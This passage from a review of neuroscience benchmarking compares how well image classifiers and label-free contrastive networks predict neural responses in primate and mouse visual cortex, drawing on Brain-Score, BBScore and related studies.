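The public Brain-Score platform now covers V1 and V2 as well as V4 and IT. According to BERG's *brainscore_vision*, the documentation of a toolbox that simulates neural responses, the public benchmarks it uses for V1 and V2 are based on 102 and 103 neurons, recorded while macaques looked at patches of synthetic texture. The V4 and IT benchmarks still use the recordings from the original study, and all four use partial least squares for the mapping. Because the early and later areas were tested with different kinds of pictures, a network that scores better on V1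 than on IT may simply be better at predicting responses to textures.

Since submitters must assign layers to areas in advance, the platform no longer searches for the best layer on each benchmark. Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision* stores these assignments with the score when possible. Fixing the layers in advance prevents a network from using a different IT layer for every new IT dataset, but submitters can still try all the layers on public data first. In their 2020 paper, Schrimpf and colleagues also required submitters to state how large a picture appears in the network's field of view, since the size of an object on the retina affects how neurons respond.

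If test data are public, researchers may tune their networks to the benchmark. Some laboratories therefore let Brain-Score use their recordings without releasing them, and people who run Brain-Score on their own computers can access only the public benchmarks. In 2020 the Brain-Score team also proposed limiting how often people could see their test scores, perhaps to once a week, and continually adding new experiments. The team would not object if a network eventually fitted all the old benchmarks, provided it kept predicting the new ones.

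Researchers can now contribute data, image sets, metrics, benchmarks and networks to Brain-Score as separate plugins. The platform includes dozens of experimental datasets, according to MIT Quest, a research initiative that develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. Brain-Score 2.0 added language models and benchmarks for them. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, a 2024 analysis of the platform's data, divides the vision benchmarks into neural, behavioural and engineering groups.

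Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page ranks networks by their average score over all benchmarks, so adding a benchmark can change a network's rank. The 2020 paper suggested averaging within each brain area first and then across areas. This would prevent an area with many benchmarks from dominating the average, but it would not solve unequal spread.

Current scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means a network has reached the ceiling. In one example from the Brain-Score repository, a raw score of 0.2255 and a ceiling of 0.8158 give a final score of 0.0764. In another, from an older copy of Brain-Score, 0.428 and 0.749 give 0.326. Both results match dividing the raw score by the ceiling and then squaring. The ceiling of 0.8158 is very close to the 2018 reliability for IT, which suggests that the platform still omits the square root. If so, DenseNet-169's original IT result would appear as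 0.55 on today's scale, although the network explains about 45% of the explainable variance.

### BBScore and two larger datasets

Researchers who use Brain-Score fix most choices in advance so that their results are comparable. BBScore, a toolkit from a Stanford laboratory, leaves more of these choices open. *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026) describes over 60 ready-made networks and 21 metrics, including RSA and methods that match individual network units to individual neurons. Users choose which layers to test and can run the same network with several metrics.

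The default method is ridge regression. It keeps all the features of a layer but penalises large weights, choosing *w* to minimise

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *X*ᵢ*w*)² + *α* Σ*w*ⱼ²

where *X*ᵢ holds the features of picture *i*. A larger *α* shrinks the weights more, and the toolkit selects its value by testing several on held-out parts of the training data. Partial least squares limits overfitting by allowing only a few combinations of features, whereas ridge regression allows all of them but keeps their weights small. The same layer can therefore get different scores from the two methods.

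The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), one of two BBScore datasets that appear often in recent work on label-free networks, contains human fMRI responses to photographs of everyday scenes. BBScore uses about 1,000 photographs that four participants all saw in a 7-tesla scanner, which is stronger than most. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres on a side. BBScore has separate NSD benchmarks for V1 to V4 and for larger regions, including the ventral stream.

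The THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD) contains recordings from 1,024 sites in each of two macaques, spread across V1, V4 and IT. The monkeys saw 22,248 object pictures, 12 from each of 1,854 categories. A regression can be fitted to nearly nine times as many pictures as in the original Brain-Score data, with a far wider range of objects. The test set has only 100 pictures, each shown 30 times. For a single site with a true correlation of 0.6, the sampling error over 100 pictures is about 0.06. Two networks tested on the same pictures share much of this error, but a small difference between them could still depend on which 100 pictures the experimenters chose.

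For NSD, BBScore calculates each voxel's ceiling from its signal-to-noise ratio and sets a threshold of 0.2 for that ratio. If the ratio compares standard deviations and each picture appears three times, a voxel at the threshold has a ceiling of about 0.33. Dividing by that ceiling roughly triples the raw correlation and any error in it. A higher threshold would give more stable scores but cover less of the cortex.

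The main scoring conventions compare as follows:

| | Brain-Score, 2018 | Brain-Score platform | BBScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping to neurons or voxels | Partial least squares | Depends on the benchmark; often partial least squares | Ridge regression by default |
| Layer | Best of a hand-picked set | Submitter commits to one per area | User chooses |
| Neural score | Raw correlation | Scaled so that 1 is the ceiling; examples fit a squared ratio | By default, correlation divided by the ceiling |
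| Overall score | Average of V4, IT and behaviour | Average of all benchmarks | None by default; one result per benchmark |

Some researchers now study the mapping itself. In *scaling brain models*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) define a brain model as a network together with its learned mapping to the recordings, so a score applies to the two together. They vary both the network and the mapping, across eight datasets and more than 600 models.

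### Comparing models with another brain

All the ceilings described so far assume that a perfect model would predict everything repeatable about a particular neuron's responses. That may be too much to expect of a general model of vision, since no two monkeys have identical brains. Schrimpf and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 and suggested that a fairer ceiling would reflect the responses of an average monkey's neurons, but they couldn't estimate one with recordings from only two animals.

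*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes such a standard, under which a model passes if it differs from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. BBScore users can run a small version of this test with TVSD by predicting activity in one monkey's V1, V4 or IT from activity in the same area of the other monkey. This standard would usually be lower than the ceiling for a single neuron, and some networks might be much closer to it than their current scores suggest. But two monkeys provide only one pair, which is little evidence of how much monkeys vary in general.

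Two networks with the same design, training images and objective can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* points out that the usual ceilings don't account for this variation. The variation matters when score differences are small, such as the 0.017 between DenseNet-169 and AlexNet on IT. Before crediting a difference of that size to labels, researchers would need to know how much two classifiers' scores can differ when only their starting weights differ.

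## Does better image classification still bring better neural prediction?

If classification is the best explanation of the ventral stream, networks that classify better should also predict its neurons' activity better. That was true of the small networks that Yamins and colleagues compared in 2014. Since then, classification has improved much more than neural prediction. AlexNet's top-ranked label is correct for 57.7% of ImageNet test photographs, while some later networks exceed 85%.

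### The link weakens above 70% accuracy

When Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018, they compared each network's overall score with its ImageNet accuracy. The two correlated at 0.92 among networks below 70% accuracy, but the correlation was not significant above that level. PNASNet, the most accurate network they tested at 82.9%, ranked 13th on Brain-Score, two places below ResNet-18, which had an accuracy of 69.8%.

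Part of the 0.92 correlation may simply reflect that training improves both classification and neural prediction. Many of the networks below 70% were BaseNets, small relatives of AlexNet that the team built with varied settings and saved at different stages of training. Those saved early are likely to do badly on every test.

The overall score also hides differences between its three parts:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
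|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best BaseNet | 47.6% | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.338 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 |

The best BaseNet predicted IT as well as PNASNet, although it classified fewer than half of the photographs correctly. Across the full range of networks, classification accuracy correlated most strongly with behaviour scores and least with V4 scores. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.93 for behaviour, 0.80 for IT and 0.68 for V4, but its plots give 0.86, 0.72 and 0.56.

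Among the 18 networks with classification accuracy above 70%, accuracy correlates weakly with the published scores for behaviour (0.05), IT (0.20) and V4 (−0.36). With so few networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 in either direction to be statistically significant. These networks also differ little in accuracy, which makes any trend harder to detect.

Schrimpf and colleagues compared PNASNet with people on 5,520 combinations of a picture and an alternative object. The two differed little on 61% of them, people did clearly better on 35%, and PNASNet did clearly better on 4%, so a more accurate network could still come closer to human behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf later found that, across over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, the match to human behaviour kept improving with scale while the match to neurons levelled off.

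### Reports of a decline

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported that the trend had reversed. They first looked at the Brain-Score website's results for 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings. On all three, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted IT less well than some less accurate networks.

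They then tested 135 networks on recordings that show which parts of a photograph drive a neuron. Each of two monkeys saw only 14 photographs, but the experimenters showed each photograph in many positions, 256 for one monkey and 49 for the other, so that different parts fell where the neurons respond. The 95 neurons were in face patches, parts of IT that respond especially strongly to faces, though these neurons also responded to other things.

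The team scored the networks much as Brain-Score did in 2018, and again found that more accurate networks predicted IT less well. Self-supervised training made no difference, and neither did adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes.

Pictures unlike those in ImageNet may explain the decline in the older recordings, which used greyscale objects on unrelated backgrounds, but they can't easily explain it in the newer ones. A simple classifier could tell the older pictures from ImageNet photographs 98.7% of the time. For the 28 photographs in the newer recordings, its accuracy was only 56.5%, which was not significantly better than chance, although 28 photographs are a small sample.

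The evidence for an actual decline is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its main example is that ConvNext tiny, with 74.3% accuracy, predicted IT as well as a ResNet with 84.9%, which fits a plateau. The paper also emphasises the best neural scores at each level of accuracy. Those scores depend partly on how many networks there are at each level, since a larger group is more likely to include an unusually good one.

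Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to newer networks. They report a turning point on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network has to match | Where the trend turned |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score IT | IT responses to pictures of objects | At about 70% ImageNet accuracy, with about half the neural variance explained |
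| Mapped IT recordings | IT responses to each part of a photograph | At TResNet, a faster version of ResNet |
| ClickMe | The parts of a photograph that people find important for recognition | At an adversarially trained ResNet that captured about half the variance in the human maps |

The study with the mapped recordings tested several hundred networks from a public library. It measured their accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one photograph and on which other researchers had tested five people. 111 networks, or 30%, performed at a human level, and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

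The team also found that, among networks less accurate than TResNet, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data each went with a better match to IT. Among the more accurate networks, the number of layers, the number of weights, the type of architecture and the variety of training data all failed to explain differences in how well they matched IT.

### Do accurate networks use different parts of the picture?

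Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that the most accurate networks recognise objects with visual strategies unlike those of primates. Their evidence comes largely from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important, and those parts appear on a blank canvas until a neural network recognises the object. Averaging the players' marks gives an importance map for each photograph.

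A comparable map for a network shows how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) correlated the two kinds of map for 84 networks and divided each correlation by the agreement among people. DenseNet-121 had the best match, at only 38%. ConvNext had the highest classification accuracy, 85.8%, but its match was 22%, no more than that of a network with 63% accuracy. People tended to mark the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the background.

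Two further tests gave similar results. One used 200 photographs for which both players in the game were human. In the other, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. More accurate networks tended to differ more from people in how their performance improved as more of the picture became visible.

This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the change in strategy caused the poorer match to IT. Both could result from something else about recent networks. A better test is to change the strategy and see whether neural prediction improves.

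### Training networks on the regions people use

Fel and colleagues developed a method for doing this, called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss when the network's map differs from the human one:

loss = classification loss + *λ*₁ Σₛ ‖*z*(*N*ₛ)⁺ − *z*(*H*ₛ)⁺‖ + *λ*₂ Σ*w*²

Here *N*ₛ and *H*ₛ are the network's map and the human map, blurred and shrunk to scale *s*. The function *z* gives both maps the same average and spread, and ⁺ sets values below the average to zero, so only the more important regions count. The last term discourages large weights *w*, and the two *λ* values set the strength of each penalty. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs have human maps, and for the rest the network learns from the label alone.

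The maps from a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how to combine information from them, went from a 28.7% match with people to 72.6%. The network's ImageNet accuracy also rose by 4%.

In 2023 Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way and tested them on the mapped IT recordings. The harmonized networks explained 50–60% of the variance and predicted responses significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks in all three sets of neurons, two from one monkey and one from the other. Since the method leaves the architecture unchanged, the team concluded that training contributes more to the mismatch than architecture does.

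That conclusion may be right, but these recordings favour the method because the neurons came from face patches and ClickMe players often mark animals' faces. Training on their maps could therefore help with these neurons in particular. It could also help by making the network ignore backgrounds. Training on outlines of the main object, without human judgement about which parts matter, would help separate these possibilities. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well for networks with accuracies above 85%, since the six networks had accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%.

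The remedy still requires human supervision, because harmonized networks learn from category labels and from a second kind of human information.

### Decline or plateau?

In more recent work with a different set of networks, better classifiers still predicted neural activity better, although the gains were smaller at higher accuracies. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared classifiers of several architectures on eight datasets. On the same V4 and IT recordings that Brain-Score used in 2018, ImageNet accuracy correlated with neural prediction at 0.70 for V4 and 0.83 for IT. On TVSD, where monkeys saw colour photographs, the correlation for IT was 0.82. Even among networks above 40% accuracy, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.67 with the average score across all eight datasets.

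These results don't directly contradict the reports of a decline. The networks in this analysis were trained on at most 1.4 million images, and many on far fewer, so much of the variation in their accuracy comes from how much training they had. Probably few of them reached accuracies above 80%, where a decline would be clearest. But Gokce and colleagues also tested 12 networks from a public library, most of them trained on far more data, up to 2.2 billion images. Their scores stayed close to the plateau predicted from the smaller networks, whereas a steep general decline should have put them below it.

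The answer also depends on how similarity is measured. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used the older V4 and IT recordings but did not fit the network to the neurons. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of a network's activations that best separated the two, and did the same for each monkey's neurons. This placed each picture on a scale from "car" to "plane", once for the network and once for the monkey. The decision variable correlation measures how closely the two agree about which individual cars are most plane-like.

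On this measure, agreement between two monkeys was 0.57, while agreement between 43 ImageNet classifiers and the monkeys averaged only 0.29. Agreement was lower for the more accurate classifiers, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement. It was also below the 0.29 average for networks trained on larger datasets (0.24) and for adversarially trained networks (0.27).

The results can be compared as follows:

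| Study | Brain data | Measure | Trend with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues | V4 and IT, greyscale objects | Regression, best layer | No significant trend in the overall score above 70% |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | IT, greyscale objects and photographs | Regression, best layer | Decline among accurate networks |
| Qian and colleagues | V4 and IT, greyscale objects | Decision variable correlation, last layer before the category outputs | Decline |
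| Gokce and colleagues | Eight datasets, monkey and human | Regression, one chosen layer per area | Rise with shrinking gains |

The type of picture doesn't explain the disagreement, since the greyscale objects appear in every row and photographs produced both a decline and a rise. The choice of networks and measure seems more important. Regression can use any features in a layer that help to predict neural responses, even if the network hardly uses them to classify. Qian and colleagues looked only at the features that best separate the categories, near the end of the network, where training on ImageNet labels has the most direct influence. A very accurate network could therefore keep the features that predict IT while sorting objects in a less brain-like way.

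The evidence better supports a plateau in neural predictivity than a decline as classification improves. Several studies with different networks and recordings found that gains shrink or stop, whereas a decline appears mainly in collections of ready-made networks that differ in many ways. The evidence for a decline in agreement about individual pictures is stronger, but it comes from only two monkeys.

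### What a plateau implies

A plateau in neural prediction is enough to make ImageNet accuracy a poor guide for choosing models of the brain. In 2014, researchers could search for more accurate networks and expect them to be better models of IT. Today, they have little reason to expect a network with 85% accuracy to predict IT better than one with 75%.

A defender of the classification view could reply that the last few points of ImageNet accuracy have little to do with recognising objects. Some of the labels are wrong, and Fel and colleagues suspect that recent gains come partly from shortcuts in the dataset. Learning to associate a watermark with a category can improve a network's accuracy, but there is no reason it should make the network a better model of IT. Cortex could still be optimised for recognition even if ImageNet no longer measures recognition well. This reply is fair, but accepting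 it means giving up the hope that progress in computer vision would automatically produce better models of the brain.

Networks trained without labels seem to reach the same plateau, so the plateau doesn't show that another objective would do better. The ten self-supervised networks in the 2023 comparison also showed the decline, and Linsley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no newer self-supervised method had produced a better model of primate vision. Gokce and colleagues found similar scores for classifiers, the self-supervised networks DINOv2 and DINOv3, and CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures.

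If such different objectives lead to about the same score, the limit may come from something the networks share, such as training on still photographs. It may also come from the amount of brain data, since Gokce and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they fitted the mapping to more neural responses.

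## Can networks trained on unlabelled images predict the ventral stream as well?

The 2014 comparison by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did not include a version of AlexNet trained on the same photographs without labels. By about 2019, contrastive learning had made networks trained without labels competitive with classifiers at recognising objects. Contrastive networks and classifiers have since turned out to predict the primate ventral stream about equally well, both in macaque recordings and in human fMRI. The choice of label-free objective matters, however, because networks trained with several non-contrastive ones predict IT much less well.

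### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive training usually starts with two altered copies, or views, of one photograph. The alterations, called augmentations, typically include enlarging a randomly chosen part of the picture, mirroring it and changing its colours. The network turns each view into an embedding, a vector of perhaps 128 numbers, and rescales it to a length of 1. To measure the similarity of two embeddings, the training procedure multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the products. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

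The two views of one photograph form a positive pair, and views of other photographs serve as negatives. Training raises the similarity of the positive pair and lowers the similarity to the negatives. Without negatives or some substitute for them, a network could make every pair perfectly similar by giving all pictures the same embedding. The loss for one view is

−log [ exp(*s*₊/*τ*) / ( exp(*s*₊/*τ*) + Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*) ) ]

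Here *s*₊ is the similarity of the positive pair, and each *s*ₖ is the similarity to one negative. The fraction is the positive pair's share of the sum of the exponentiated similarities. The temperature *τ* is a fixed number that controls how much the most similar pictures dominate that sum.

Suppose that the first view comes from a photograph of a dog, that the two negatives show another dog and a chair, and that *τ* is 0.2:

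| Compared with the first view | Similarity *s* | exp(*s*/0.2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second view of the same photograph | 0.8 | 54.6 | 72% |
| Photograph of another dog | 0.6 | 20.1 | 27% |
| Photograph of a chair | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1% |

The loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.4, the positive pair's share rises to 91% and the loss falls to 0.09. Training pushes the other dog away much more than the chair, which already contributes almost nothing. At a temperature of 0.07, a common choice, the dog would initially count more than 5,000 times as much as the chair.

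The loss pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart, even when both show dogs. But the network also has to give similar embeddings to different crops and colourings of the same dog, and the features that stay the same across those changes are often ones that other dogs share. Photographs of similar-looking things therefore tend to end up near each other.

### Local Aggregation

An early version of this approach, called instance recognition, treats every photograph as its own category. *Local Aggregation for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Embeddings* (Zhuang, Zhai and Yamins, 2019) changed the objective so that similar photographs could form groups. The method stores a running average of each training photograph's embedding and uses these averages to find two sets of neighbours for the current photograph. The background neighbours are the 4,096 photographs with the most similar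 embeddings. The close neighbours are those that a clustering algorithm puts in the same group as the current photograph.

Because a single clustering is somewhat arbitrary, the method repeats the clustering several times from different random starting points and pools the results. For ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks, the team used ten clusterings with 30,000 groups each. A group averages about 43 ImageNet photographs, whereas an ImageNet category has well over a thousand. The groups change as the embeddings improve.

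The new loss is the negative log of the close neighbours' share of the background neighbours' total:

−log [ Σ exp(*s*/*τ*) over neighbours that are both close and background / Σ exp(*s*/*τ*) over all background neighbours ]

In the example above, suppose the three pictures are the background neighbours and the clustering groups the two dogs together. The close neighbours' share is then (54.6 + 20.1)/75.7, or 99%, and the loss is only 0.01. Ordinary contrastive learning would push the other dog away most strongly, but here the network can leave it where it is. The calculation uses no labels, and if the clustering had grouped the dog with a brown sofa, training would have pulled those two together instead.

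To measure how much the network had learned about categories, the team froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its features using ImageNet's labels. A 50-layer ResNet reached 60.2% accuracy. It was the first unsupervised network, as far as the team knew, to beat an AlexNet trained directly on the labels, though AlexNet is a much older and shallower design.

### Tests on macaque neurons

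For their main comparison with the brain, Zhuang and colleagues tested networks trained with a range of label-free objectives against a classifier. The standard architecture was the 18-layer ResNet-18. The V4 and IT recordings came from the same experiments as Brain-Score's, and the V1 recordings came from a separate study in which macaques looked at natural images.

They used a different encoding model from Brain-Score's. For each neuron, it fits one set of weights for positions in the image and another for feature maps, then multiplies the two. A layer with 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions has 50,176 activations, but this model fits only 196 + 256 = 452 weights per neuron, which makes overfitting less likely. They divided each neuron's correlation by its noise ceiling, took the median over neurons, and reported the best layer for each area.

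The objectives differed in what the network had to work out from a picture:

| Objective | What the network has to do | Neural prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | Compress a picture and rebuild it | Good only in V1 |
| PredNet | Predict the next frame of a video | Below the contrastive networks |
| Colourisation | Restore the colours of a greyscale picture | Good in V4, poor in IT |
| Depth prediction | Estimate the relative distance of each pixel | Good in V4, poor in IT |
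| Contrastive predictive coding | Tell the true content of another part of the picture from alternatives | Good in V1, fair in V4 and IT |
| Instance recognition, SimCLR, Local Aggregation | Match views of a photograph, or group similar photographs | About as good as the classifier in all three areas |

The colourisation and depth results come from the earlier conference paper by Zhuang and colleagues, which covered only V4 and IT. The assessments of autoencoding and predictive coding come from *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, lecture slides by Yamins (2025), who co-wrote the study. His plots of the noise-corrected scores run from 0.70 to 0.76 for V1, from 0.70 to 0.84 for V4, and from 0.4 to 0.8 for IT. The training objective therefore matters much more in IT than in V1, where even reconstructing pixels gives useful features.

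Autoencoders probably do badly in IT partly because their loss counts every pixel. A large patch of grass can affect the loss more than a small dog, and recognising that two different patterns of pixels show the same object does not reduce it. Colourisation is more demanding because the network has to tell grass from sky to choose a colour, but local texture is often enough for this. Zhuang, Zhai and Yamins also noted that deeper networks became better at such fill-in tasks without becoming much better at recognising objects. PredNet is harder to compare because it needs video and has its own architecture, so its low score may not be entirely due to its objective.

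The safer conclusion is that the best contrastive networks match the best supervised ones in several ventral areas, though Zhuang and colleagues concluded that they match or exceed them. In the 2019 paper, the Local Aggregation network predicted V4 and IT only somewhat better than the classifier did, and the error bars showed variation across five splits of the images, not across networks with different random starting weights. Yamins wrote "not really better!" on his slides next to the later comparison with supervised networks.

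Networks trained on unlabelled images predicted these recordings as well as the classifier did, which is enough to refute the claim that only label-trained networks predict them well. Their layers also corresponded to the right areas, with middle layers best predicting V4 and later layers best predicting IT. The classifier's mistakes still resembled people's more closely, although a small number of labels narrowed that gap.

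### Tests on human fMRI

Konkle and Alvarez controlled the comparison more tightly by giving a contrastive network and a classifier nearly the same AlexNet architecture and the same photographs, augmentations and learning-rate settings. Their method, instance-prototype contrastive learning, moves the embeddings of a photograph's five views towards their average, the "prototype", and uses the 4,096 most recent images as negatives.

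The contrastive networks learned much less about ImageNet's categories. To test this, Konkle and Alvarez predicted each new image's category by a weighted vote among the labels of the 200 images with the most similar embeddings. The predictions were correct for 58.8% of images using the classifier's embeddings, 37.3% on average using those of five contrastive networks, and 3.5% using those of untrained networks. If a network's resemblance to the ventral stream depended on category knowledge, the classifier should have matched the brain much better than the contrastive networks did.

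They compared the networks with two sets of fMRI data. In one, seven people saw eight objects, each at five orientations. In the other, ten people saw 72 everyday inanimate objects. They divided the visual cortex into three regions: early visual cortex (V1 to V3), posterior occipito-temporal cortex and anterior occipito-temporal cortex.

Their measure combines an encoding model with RSA. They first fitted weights to predict each voxel's response, leaving out one picture at a time. They then calculated which pictures the predicted responses treated as similar, and correlated the result with the similarities in the measured responses. The networks accounted for these shares of the explainable variance:

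| Region | Rotated objects: contrastive | Rotated objects: classifier | Inanimate objects: contrastive | Inanimate objects: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V3 | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Posterior occipito-temporal | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Anterior occipito-temporal | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

In 56 of 60 comparisons, the contrastive network did better than the classifier or was not significantly different from it. After correction for the number of tests, the classifier was never significantly better. The tests weren't independent, though, since they reused the same two datasets and a handful of networks. Finding no significant difference is also weaker evidence than showing that two networks are equal to within a small margin. But the averages in the table don't suggest that the tests missed an advantage for labels, because the contrastive networks have the better average in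 five of the six pairs.

How well the networks did depended on the dataset. With the rotated objects, both kinds came close to the noise ceiling, perhaps because the set mixes animate and inanimate things, which are relatively easy to tell apart. With the inanimate objects, both kinds left about 70% of the explainable variance in the anterior region unexplained, and training with labels did not narrow this gap. Konkle and Alvarez found in related work that people's judgements of shape predict this region better than judgements of meaning do. They suspect that convolutional networks rely too much on texture and miss the overall shape of objects.

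One weakness of the study is that its encoding models had only 39 or 71 pictures to learn from at a time, while a layer can have tens of thousands of units. Untrained networks also did surprisingly well. They were competitive with trained networks in V1 to V3 and to some extent in the posterior region, and fell clearly behind only in the anterior region. The differences they predicted between pictures were close to zero, but correlation measures only the pattern of those differences and not their size. Similar scores for the two training objectives in early visual areas are therefore weak evidence about either objective, and the anterior region provides the more useful comparison.

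The result for rotated objects also depends on the method. With plain RSA, which doesn't fit any weights, the classifier matched the anterior region better than the contrastive networks did. Konkle and Alvarez suggest that their contrastive networks never learned to treat a rotated object as the same object, because none of the augmentations rotated the picture. The necessary information was present in the networks, but recovering it required a fitted model.

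Another fMRI comparison, *Unsupervised object learning explains face but not animate category structure*, used 96 object pictures and found that an unsupervised network explained the human data better than a supervised one for most of training.

### A generative model of face neurons

Contrastive learning isn't the only label-free method to do well in IT. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a type of autoencoder, even though ordinary autoencoders predict IT poorly. Their network, a β-VAE, compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the face from that list. Its loss is

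reconstruction error + *β* × KL

The KL term measures how far the distribution of each number departs from a standard bell curve that is the same for every picture. The term grows as the network stores more information about a face. A *β* above 1 penalises this storage more heavily, and in practice this often leads the network to represent a separate feature with each number, such as age or the direction of the head. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

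Higgins and colleagues then compared single units in the β-VAE with single neurons in a macaque face patch. This is a much stricter test than fitting an encoding model, which can combine thousands of units to predict one neuron. The β-VAE's units matched individual neurons more closely than those of several alternatives, including deep classifiers and a hand-designed model of face perception. The team could also reconstruct new faces from the activity of a handful of neurons.

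These results don't show that a β-VAE would beat a classifier on Brain-Score, because a network can contain all the information needed to predict a neuron without having a single unit that behaves like it. They also cover only faces, and although the images had no labels, restricting the training set to faces is a form of category information. Still, the study adds a second kind of objective that can produce IT-like features without labels, and the label-free network did better on single-unit matching.

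### Contrastive networks beat classifiers in the mouse

In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for contrastive learning than anyone has found in primates with ordinary encoding models. They used responses from 1,731 units in six visual areas, recorded while mice looked at 118 natural scenes 50 times each. They fitted the encoding models on half the scenes and tested them on the other half. The training images were only 64 pixels wide because mice have poor eyesight.

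The table compares classifiers with networks that had the same architecture but learned through instance recognition. Neural scores are noise-corrected, and accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs a linear classifier could label from the network's features (or, for the supervised networks, their own accuracy):

| Architecture | Neural score: classifier | Neural score: contrastive | Accuracy: classifier | Accuracy: contrastive |
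|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 37.3% | 41.3% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.2% | 37.8% | 58.3% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 35.8% | 39.0% | 53.3% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 39.5% | 63.6% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.7% | 39.1% | 65.2% | 40.1% |

The contrastive network predicted neural responses better than the supervised network with every architecture, although it was always far worse at labelling photographs. The best score, though low in absolute terms, is about 90% of the score Nayebi and colleagues got when they predicted one mouse's neurons from another's. Networks trained to predict depth scored barely higher than untrained ones, and they similarly failed to predict responses in primate IT.

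Nayebi and colleagues attribute the advantage to what mice need from vision. Most ImageNet categories mean nothing to a mouse, which may be better off with general-purpose features. To test this, they used the contrastive AlexNet as the visual system of a simulated rodent that had to find rewards in a virtual environment. The rodent did better with this network than with the supervised version. They describe the primate visual system as more dominated by categorisation than the mouse's.

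That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that categorisation shaped the primate system. The mouse areas may depend on less complex features, which training on fine-grained categories could degrade. In one architecture, even an autoencoder predicted the mouse areas slightly better than the classifier (37.3% against 36.6%), which fits this alternative. The safest conclusion is that contrastive networks can predict a visual cortex well without becoming good classifiers.

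Mice also provide direct evidence that visual cortex can learn without instruction. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded from up to 90,000 neurons at a time while mice learned visual tasks for rewards. Most of the changes in visual cortex also appeared in mice that saw the same stimuli without rewards. This matters for the claim about development because reward is one of the everyday signals that might stand in for labels. Only the mice with a task developed a signal that predicted reward, in the higher visual areas towards the front. That signal may support supervised learning, so both kinds of learning could occur in visual cortex.

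### Have newer methods moved ahead?

Label-free networks have become much better at recognising objects since the first comparisons. If a lack of category knowledge had been limiting their neural scores, those scores should have risen too. Konkle and Alvarez tested this with newer contrastive networks, including SimCLR, MoCo v2 and SwAV, some of which rival supervised classifiers at labelling ImageNet photographs. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 73% across all the networks in this comparison, but the more accurate networks explained responses to the 72 inanimate objects no better than the others.

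Many newer methods have also dropped the negatives. BYOL, for example, trains one network to predict the embedding that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to another view of the same photograph. Masked autoencoders are given only a quarter of a picture and trained to fill in the rest. The mouse study includes three methods without negatives, SimSiam, Barlow Twins and VICReg. With AlexNet they scored between 39.2% and 40.0%, within about two percentage points of the contrastive methods and above the classifier's 37.3%. SimSiam scored in this range even though a linear classifier could label only 6.8% of ImageNet photographs from its features. Other ways of keeping the embeddings from collapsing evidently work about as well as pushing photographs apart.

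In primates, self-supervised networks and classifiers still appear to predict the ventral stream roughly equally well. Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*, describe recent self-supervised networks as having matched or surpassed classifiers at predicting IT neurons. Gokce and colleagues also found similar scores for classifiers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, though those networks differ in training data as well as in objective. Controlled comparisons, which use the same architecture and photographs for both kinds of network, are better evidence about labels, but they mostly involve older and smaller networks.

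### Do augmentations and curated photographs replace the labels?

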